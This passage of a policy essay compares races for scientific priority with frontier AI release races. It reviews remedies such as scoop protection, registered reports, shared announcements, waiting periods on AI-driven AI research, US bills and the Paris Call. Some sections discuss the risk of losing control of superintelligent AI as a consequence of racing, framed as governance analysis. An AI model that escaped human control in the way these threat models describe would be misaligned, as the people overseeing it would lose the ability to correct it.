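| Repair | Others can redo the work | The company can change a model on its own computers, but can't undo an attack | Less for ordinary faults only |
| Rivalry between states | Occasional national pride | Governments treat leadership as a matter of security | More |

### The prize and second place

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes AI companies as racing for market share and investors' cash. His example is Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

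In Hill and Stein's model, a bigger prize doesn't by itself make scientists hurry, because careless work also loses them a share of that prize. The result changes if the loss from carelessness is a fixed amount, however big the prize. Suppose skipping a test saves a company a month but adds a one in a thousand chance of an accident that would cost it $10 billion, for an expected loss of $10 million. The company does better to run the test if the month is worth $1 million and to skip it if the month is worth $100 million, even though skipping it is equally dangerous to everyone else in both cases.

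How much a company loses by coming second is harder to estimate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that the first company can lock in customers and buy up scarce hardware, data and talent, but a later one can benefit from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, think leads are short. They say developers change places in the rankings every month, and cite industry observers who think users switch between models according to cost and convenience.

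If second place in an AI release race is worth a lot, companies have less reason to rush, according to Hill and Stein's model. But a company that delays a launch could lose customers quickly if switching is easy.

Companies' beliefs about the value of coming second may matter more than its actual value. Structural biologists, for example, greatly overestimate how much being scooped would harm them. Some people in AI expect the loser to get nothing, because the winner will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions this, arguing that a country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15, but not necessarily rivals one step behind. Rivals can also catch up by stealing the leader's model or training their own on its answers.

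### Repeated releases and visible rivals

The race to be first to determine a protein's structure ends when one team succeeds. AI development may instead be what Askell and colleagues call a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead with no end point. Missing one launch matters less in such a race, because another follows soon. A company also deals with the same customers and regulators repeatedly, which gives it a reason to protect its reputation.

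But small risks add up over repeated releases. If each release carries an independent 1% chance of a serious accident, a company that makes 20 releases has about an 18% chance of at least one. Repeated success can also make a known fault look acceptable, as happened with the space shuttle's O-rings. In this respect, a release race is more like NASA's schedule of repeated shuttle flights than a race to solve a protein's structure.

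Public rankings show how a company's released models compare with its rivals'. This could reassure a company that is worried about a competitor that doesn't exist, but theorists find that teams take more risks when they learn that a rival is close, at least if a small lead decides who wins. The rankings also leave out internal models, so companies still have to guess what their rivals will release next.

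Rivals also learn from a release which methods work. Arbel and Tokson describe the effect of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the model's release in September 2024 proved that the approach could succeed. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

### Large companies and outside checks

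A hurried principal investigator may have nobody in the laboratory who can say no, whereas a frontier AI developer has safety staff and lawyers. But safety staff reduce the danger only if they can delay a launch, which the engineers who objected to launching Challenger could not do. An AI developer can also pay for more testers and computers to finish the same checks sooner, which is often impossible for a crystallographer waiting for a crystal to grow.

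Large numbers of users can find faults that a company's testers missed, but only once the model is in use. Users also can't see which tests the company dropped. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who can't judge the safety of the aircraft's software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that companies in a race will also keep their research secret so that rivals can't copy it, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

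### Harm and repair

Poor protein structures mainly harm people who rely on them, but an AI model can harm people who never chose to use it. Askell and colleagues compare this to a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' owners, and led to the recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens in 2018. Companies have less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers.

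Later teams took years to repair much of the rushed work on proteins, but an AI company can sometimes act much faster. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes companies releasing a model gradually, keeping it on their own computers, or withdrawing it if the risk proves unacceptable. If a model gives wrong answers about tax, the company can correct it within days, so an early launch may do little lasting harm. But the company can't recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded, or undo a cyberattack. Being able to fix a model after release may also encourage companies to launch sooner, which is safe only if the faults turn out to be fixable.

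### Rivalry between states

Governments treat second place in AI as a threat to security, which they don't usually do in scientific priority races, even though He Jiankui's supporters took national pride in his work. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is unusually direct evidence of an official accepting a risk because of a race, though it concerns the armed forces and not a commercial launch.

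In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that states have less reason to sacrifice safety in a race over civilian AI. Accidents mostly harm the country that allows them, they write, so its government has a reason to prevent them. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. The comparison works for a faulty medical program in one country's hospitals, but less well for an AI agent that can attack computers anywhere.

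### The case that science understates the danger

Some authors think the prospect of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, makes an AI race much more dangerous than a scientific one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race to build superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing to build it raises the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy.

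*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. It also describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. If five companies independently judge whether a dangerous kind of model is safe to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. Science has this problem too, as He Jiankui's experiment shows, but an AI race adds strong commercial and political reasons to go ahead.

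Racing could also leave less time for safety research. If companies develop models twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that faster progress gives safety researchers more capable models to study, and that these models may help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much safety research consists of detecting danger, which helps little if a company won't stop when it finds some. Who is right therefore depends partly on whether companies in a race act on bad test results. OpenAI did when it delayed Astra, but this is only one case and the delay was short.

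### The case that science overstates the danger

AI companies have to worry about customers, courts and regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor say that races to the bottom on safety have been common in industry, for example among steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies, and that regulation can end them by making companies pay for the harm they cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that careless companies can lose. Waymo, which was cautious about putting its self-driving cars on the road, became the leader in safety and overtook its more aggressive competitor Cruise, which lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to Waymo's success. But the comparison covers only four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, was also aggressive and had not yet clearly suffered for it.

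Car crashes are also easy to trace to a particular car. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample. Researchers still dispute how much harm the companies' algorithms do, and market forces have arguably failed to make the companies careful. Some AI harms will be easy to trace, like crashes, and others will be harder to trace, like the effects of social media. Their argument is also mostly about how companies use AI in products, not how developers create more powerful models.

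Liability is another check. Arbel and Tokson expect that if governments stopped treating AI as a race, developers would take the time to test their models, "if only to avoid liability". But Askell and colleagues think that customers, liability and regulation all give AI companies weaker incentives to be safe than companies in other industries have. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adds that competition can distort any profit incentive to be safe. It quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company said it was worried about development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

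In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls liability vital but insufficient on its own, and quotes Amodei making a similar point. Liability works best when a court can identify who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay for it, but the worst accidents might meet neither condition.

### Whether a careful company should lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a careful company can make the whole industry safer by competing well, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and may copy its practices to attract staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice after hearing this a few times.

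Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he now wants companies to slow down.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify this, because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place. Karpf asks whether the industry should set its own pace, since the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company, because its rivals slow down only partially.

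The main evidence for the Race to the Top is Amodei's own account of hiring. Mowshowitz points out that a recruit might praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic. Researchers could test the Race to the Top by recording when each company adopted a safety practice and whether its rivals followed, though rivals might also have acted because of new laws or public criticism.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

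Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talking about AI as a race could itself be risky, for example by encouraging people to cut corners on safety. Critics also say companies use the idea of a race to fight regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes one case, involving a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

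Some critics doubt that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and cared more about using AI throughout the economy. They think the real race is between American companies, which use China as a justification. The publication Transformer reported that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

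However, the heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to do it. These critiques are also less independent than they look, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the Wire China article and the research behind the Transformer article.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to explain why beliefs about a rival matter. In it, two countries each decide whether to race, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

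| What the countries do | Payoffs if racing looks attractive | Payoffs after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the middle column, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In the last column, racing gains nothing if the other country waits, but yields 1 instead of 0 if the other races. A country with any doubt that its rival will wait would therefore race, unless its choice affects what the rival does.

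Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the first country does. Racing then earns 1. If the first country waits and the rival races with probability q, waiting earns 3(1 − q) on average, which is more than 1 if q is below two-thirds. The exact threshold means little, since they chose the numbers only to rank the outcomes. But the example shows that the two sides disagree about how the rival would respond, because those who want to race think it will race anyway, while their critics think that racing would provoke it.

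Arbel and Tokson add that a race gives companies "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Nobody has shown that speeches about China made a company drop a particular test, and American companies would compete for customers even without such speeches.

### Which findings carry over

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that people hurry when they believe a rival is close, even if they are wrong. Hill and Stein's survey found this in fields from physics to social psychology, so it doesn't seem to depend on how one field awards credit. The finding also supports critics of describing AI development as a race, because exaggerating a rival's progress could make a company hurry as much as real progress would. The shuttle inquiries may apply even more directly, since an AI company with a launch date is, like NASA, a large organisation whose managers can put a schedule ahead of a known fault.

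Hill and Stein's model of speed and quality applies to AI releases only if its assumptions are changed. An AI company can pay to run more checks at once, gets another chance at the next release, and may harm people outside the race. The prediction that the most promising projects lose the most quality is especially uncertain for AI, because the most capable models probably face the fiercest competition but also get the most safety testing.

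For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready. If they had to wait for outside approval before a launch, the UCSF insulin case could apply. A company that waited might then fall behind one that ignored the rule, unless regulators could catch and punish the violation.

The sizes of the effects found in scientific races don't carry over to AI release races. We can't use lost citations to estimate lost revenue, or the drop in the quality of protein structures to estimate how many safety tests a company will skip.

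Two of the best arguments for the priority rule are also weaker for AI releases. Scientists must disclose a discovery to get credit for it, but a company can profit from a model it never releases. In Kitcher's example, chemists leave a crowded method because only one of them can win the prize. If several companies can make money from the same method, they have less reason to try a different one.

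## Ways to take the pressure out of a race

People can make a race less hurried by changing the prize for winning, the speed at which anyone may work, or the number of rivals. Scientists and journals have tried all three to improve research and reduce quarrels over credit. The scientific remedies described here were not designed to protect safety. The 1974 pause in gene splicing was, but the scientists behind it were worried about dangerous experiments and weren't trying to slow a race.

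### Protecting the runner-up

Structural biologists who lose a race get fewer citations mainly because their paper ends up in a less prominent journal. A journal can therefore prevent much of the loss by disregarding a rival's earlier publication. *PLOS Biology* adopted such a policy in January 2018, and its editors explained it in *The importance of being second* (2018). A scooped team can submit its own paper within six months of the rival's work appearing in a journal or as a preprint, a manuscript posted online before peer review. The editors may consider later papers case by case, and every paper must still meet the journal's usual standards for depth and importance. They argued that readers can trust a result more when two groups find it independently than when a costly replication is arranged later.

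PLOS's other selective journals, such as *PLOS Medicine* and *PLOS Genetics*, used to offer scoop protection only from the day authors submitted a paper. The protection now also covers the six months before submission. Under the current terms in PLOS's *Complementary Research*, a journal can extend that period if the authors had already posted the same version of their manuscript as a preprint. The authors must cite and discuss the paper that scooped them.

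EMBO Press, which publishes *The EMBO Journal*, usually gives authors three months to revise a paper, and its editors promise that a competing paper published in that time will not count against the authors. *eLife* also let authors publish findings that a rival had recently published, according to Biocompare. In 2023 it stopped accepting or rejecting papers after peer review, and it now publishes them with their reviews. Its editors still decide which papers to review, so being scooped could hurt a paper's chances at that stage.

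There is little data on how scientists use these policies. In *The importance of being second*, a blog post that reuses the editorial's title, PLOS called its editors' experience "exemplary" and described the scooped studies as thorough and of high quality, but it didn't say how many there were or compare them with other papers. One early case involved the gene-editing researchers Jin-Soo Kim and Jacob Corn. According to their account, *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped* (Kim and Corn, 2018), Corn's group submitted its paper only days after Kim's came out. The policy gave the group a good place to publish a nearly finished study, but it can't have given them much extra time to work on it.

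A six-month limit may also do less to slow scientists down than it seems. In the earlier worked example based on Hill and Stein's model, two teams start up to a year apart and the winner takes all the credit, which gives a quality of 0.48. If a team finishing within six months of its rival also gets full credit, at no cost to the winner, quality rises only to 0.57, because each extra month of work still makes the team more likely to miss the window. If the teams start at most four months apart, a team that works at its rival's pace always finishes within the window, and the protection raises quality from 0.24 to 0.91. Such protection should therefore help most in the closest races.

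The benefit also depends on which journals take part. A biologist who hopes to publish in *Nature* gains little from knowing that *PLOS Biology* would take the paper if a rival published first. But scientists greatly overestimate their chance of being scooped, so a well-known promise might calm some of them even if they never need it. Researchers could test this by checking whether papers in PLOS journals included larger samples or more control experiments after each journal changed its rules.

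Scoop protection slowed the race in Tiokhin and colleagues' simulation, but Tiokhin told Biocompare that it was "no panacea". He also wanted it to be harder for scientists to start a study, for example by having others criticise their plans first.

### Registered reports and preprints

In a registered report, scientists send a journal their question, methods and planned sample size before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the team follows the plan. The team keeps its place in the journal even if a rival publishes first during data collection, and it can't save time by shrinking the sample.

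Reasonable evidence suggests that registered reports differ from ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that 96% of a random sample of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked researchers to judge 29 registered reports and 57 similar papers on 19 criteria, including the rigour of the methods, and the registered reports scored higher on average on all of them. However, scientists chose which format to use. Careful scientists may prefer registered reports, and scientists may use them for ideas they think will probably fail.

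Neither comparison measured haste. Review of the plan can take months, and a team that fears a rival may decide it can't wait. The format also suits a test of a stated hypothesis much better than an attempt to grow a crystal or isolate a gene, where nobody can write down in advance what will work. Scientists are most likely to race on projects of this second kind.

A preprint can establish within days who was first. Vale and Hyman, in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, divide priority into disclosure, when scientists release a discovery to the world, and validation, when others assess whether it is right and important. A journal paper combines disclosure with a first round of validation, so a team can lose its claim while a slow reviewer holds up the paper. A preprint records the date of disclosure without waiting for review, so the reviewers can take their time. The neuroscientist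 Eve Marder wrote in *eLife* that preprints can also alert researchers to other groups with similar findings.

Those groups can then try to publish together. *Fear of being scooped is fuelling the replication crisis in research* (Hardy, 2021) argues that back-to-back papers reinforce each other and that preprints could make them easier to arrange. But PLOS notes that many biologists avoid posting preprints because they don't want to tip off competitors.

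Preprints let a team with a finished paper establish priority without waiting months for publication, which removes one reason to hurry. But they may add pressure on teams that are still working, because rivals can claim the discovery as soon as they have a draft, before any reviewer has asked for another experiment. Since preprints mainly settle disputes over who was first, it is an open question whether they make scientists hurry less overall.

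### Sharing the credit

In particle physics, large collaborations put most would-be rivals on one team. Thousands of people sign the same paper, usually in alphabetical order, and no member can publish ahead of the others because colleagues must approve the paper first.

Teams that still have outside rivals can reduce the pressure by announcing their results together. ATLAS and CMS, two collaborations of about 3,000 people each, searched for the Higgs boson at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They worked separately so that each could check the other's results. On 4 July 2012 they announced the discovery at the same seminar, and their papers later appeared together in one journal. Neither could lose the race by a few days, but both were still hurrying to meet the deadline of a major conference that week, using data collected until about two weeks earlier.

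A smaller collaboration, BICEP2, had no such arrangement. In March 2014 the team, which ran a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had detected ripples in space from the first moments of the universe. Its members had only limited information about dust in our galaxy, which can produce a similar signal. The team behind the Planck satellite had better measurements but had not yet published them. The two teams later pooled their data and reported in early 2015 that dust could explain much of the signal. Brian Keating, who worked on BICEP2, later wrote that his colleagues had feared being beaten by Planck. If he is right, the race contributed to a mistake that the teams then corrected by cooperating.

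Shared credit also has limits outside the collaboration. Hiring committees want to know what each person did, and a science Nobel Prize can go to no more than three people.

### Announcing together

The joint reading of Darwin's and Wallace's work in 1858 is the most famous coordinated announcement. When Wallace's essay arrived, Darwin wrote that he would "far rather burn my whole book" than have anyone think he had behaved badly. He let his friends Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker decide what to do. On 1 July they presented extracts from Darwin's unpublished writings, followed by Wallace's essay, to the Linnean Society in London. Nobody had asked Wallace, who was in what is now Indonesia, but he was pleased when he found out.

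The reading settled the question of credit before it became a quarrel, but Darwin did not slow down. He put aside the huge book he was writing and finished a much shorter one, *On the Origin of Species*, in little more than a year. The haste probably helped readers, since Darwin had already spent twenty years checking the idea. It would have been more worrying in someone with two months of evidence.

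The open race to sequence the human genome ended with the two sides sharing the credit. It began in 1998, when Craig Venter's company, soon named Celera Genomics, said it would read the whole sequence faster than the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The public project brought forward its target for a draft. By 2000 the two sides were insulting each other in the press, and Ari Patrinos, an official at the US Department of Energy, invited Venter and Francis Collins, the head of the public project, to his house to negotiate. On 26 June they appeared with President Bill Clinton at the White House for a joint announcement.

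Neither side had finished sequencing the genome. The public draft covered about 90%, and a scientist had pieced it together only days earlier. John Sulston, who led the British part of the project, later wrote that the organisers chose the date because Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, were both free. The public project declared its sequence complete in 2003, and other researchers filled the last large gaps in 2022. The truce was partial, as the two sides disagreed about access to Celera's data and published in different journals in February 2001, though in the same week.

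In both cases, the agreement came too late to affect most of the work. Rivals who promised at the start to announce together would have much less reason to cut corners, if each trusted the other to keep the promise. But they would first have to know about each other, and most structural biologists say they rarely or never share findings before publication.

### Changing the prize for AI developers

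Journal editors can offer scoop protection because they decide whether to accept a second paper. Nobody can offer it to an AI company, because thousands of customers and investors decide what a second-best model is worth.

Governments can make a careless win less profitable. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft before the US Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which a company would promise in advance to give away a share of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. That would reduce the financial gap between winning and losing, but it would matter little to a company racing for security or prestige.

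### Slowing the frontier

Most current proposals would limit speed. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers.

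The statement's signers wanted the means to slow down ready in case the world needed them, and they argued that no company or country could do it alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not call for a pause. OpenAI endorsed their idea and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to the text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Supporting future tools requires very little of a company today, so the endorsement is weak evidence that OpenAI would use them.

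In a more specific plan from November 2026, Dario Amodei proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and slower frontier AI development in general. Government agencies or organisations they license would carry out the tests. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

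The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build better ones. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. During that time, staff and outside evaluators could study the new model before it influenced its successor.

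Anthropic will try a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

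Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated what these measures would achieve (*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). The table gives his median results.

| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

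In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay slows the race by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These forecasts are highly uncertain, and the one for the longer wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. But they show why delaying one step can delay the whole race by much less. Similarly, a scientist who holds back a paper for six weeks but spends the time on the next experiment slows down by less than six weeks.

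Lifland supports the waiting period but would go further. He would prefer to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, and thinks they should pause that research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

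| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement | Direct limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | No |

US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act in November (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the later draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

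Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Companies might use the delay to get as far ahead as possible before the limits begin. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft in September would also have let the government block models, but it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

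### Joining a rival, or agreeing with it

OpenAI's 2018 charter says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

If every company made and believed this promise, a team that was behind would have no reason to drop precautions to catch up. This would correspond to near-zero enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and there is no public sign that it has ever invoked the clause. The promise is also hard to apply when several companies are months apart, because each could reasonably think it was the careful leader and wait for the others to help.

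The Paris Call requires less of its signers. Six countries and ten companies supported it in November 2026, and the French president's office published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The text, also available as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. They promised mechanisms to shut models down, shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate".

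The French safety group CeSIA said the Call was too weak. It contains no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so a company can keep every promise in it without delaying a release. Shared alerts could still be useful, because a company that learns quickly of a rival's accident may find the same fault in its own models.

### Which proposals science has tested

| AI proposal | Closest counterpart in science | Evidence about the counterpart |
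|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Registered reports and public scores for protein structures | Registered reports rate higher, but structural biologists hurry despite the scores |
| Government power to block a model | Certification of gene-splicing vectors in the 1970s | Most laboratories seem to have complied, but one in a race did not |
| Waiting period | The 1974 pause | No known breaches, but no measure of haste or safety |
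| Promise to assist a rival | Rival teams that pooled data, such as BICEP2 and Planck | Single cases |
| Liability, windfall clause | None | None |

Only outside testing has a scientific counterpart that researchers have measured. The evidence concerns quality and gives a modest reason to test early. Reviewers of a registered report can change the study before it begins, while a team receives scores for a protein structure after it has done the work. Evaluators inside an AI company are closer to the reviewers, and a test just before release is closer to the protein scores.

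The best evidence from science concerns the structural genomics groups. They had less reason than other groups to publish first, and their work suffered much less on promising projects. Their counterpart in AI would be a well-funded laboratory that gained nothing from releasing a model first, and none of the proposals above would create one.

### Why companies don't slow down on their own

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, asked companies that want rules why they need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of a system of approvals. He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

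Sacks is right that a company can delay its own models, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. But the delay puts that company at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. This problem is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and it also arises in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game when racing looks attractive.

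Companies could try to reduce the pressure to race by agreeing on a slower pace, but US competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back products, because customers usually suffer. The rule exists partly to protect safety. In 1969 the US government sued the main American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting guilt. An agreement between AI companies could likewise hide a decision to hold back something useful. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A law that imposed the same wait on each company would remove the need for an agreement.

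### Checking that everyone complies

A waiting period is hard to check from outside because it restricts what a company does with a model the public has never seen. Engineers could ask the new model for advice on the next one without leaving a trace in any product. A company could also dispute whether its model was "significantly" more capable, or release ten small improvements that each fell below the threshold.

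Amodei proposes embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. He compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Evaluators could examine records of how staff used each model and talk to the people involved. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. But an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, and an evaluator who finds a breach needs someone with the power to act on it.

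Deciding whether to block a model also requires judgement, because no test can settle the question. Lifland thinks disputes over these decisions are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own profit.

### Rivals who stay out, and China

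A rule that covers only the companies that agree to it can leave the most reckless company in the lead. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the United States or China. An American law would bind all the leading American companies but not Chinese ones.

Amodei thinks democratic countries can slow down moderately and still stay ahead of authoritarian ones, especially if they restrict China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back.

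Lifland accepts that the United States has time for a modest delay but doubts that it would be enough. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so only an agreement with China could provide enough time. The two men disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take. The United States can slow down alone if a few extra months would be enough. But if the work needs a decade, a 90-day wait changes little, and a foreign rival could overtake any country that waited longer.

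An agreement with China would also be hard to verify, and fewer people would be able to check. The two governments have begun to talk, and according to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't slow either side down, but it could help each learn whether the other has had an accident or is hiding one.

### The charge of regulatory capture

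Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. A large company can afford lawyers, evaluators and long approvals that would ruin a small competitor. In October, Sacks had objected to a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model, and he argued that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post).

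Supporters of strict rules attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and that Anthropic's business interests had won. The two criticisms could both be right, because regulatory capture would produce a rule that burdens small companies without restraining large ones.

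But the charge is about who writes the rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is wrong to say that no regulation is needed, but also that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf distrusts Amodei's role for similar reasons but still wants regulation, because he expects a technology to develop in whatever direction is profitable unless the law changes what is profitable.

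The parts of the plan would also hurt different companies. Licences and audits cost a small company a larger share of its budget. A waiting period mainly delays whichever company has just trained the most capable model, and gives its rivals two or three months to catch up. Anthropic would often be that company, so this part of the plan is hard to explain as an attempt to protect its lead. That argument would be weaker if regulators also made followers wait after each model that matched the leader's, because the gap would then stay the same.
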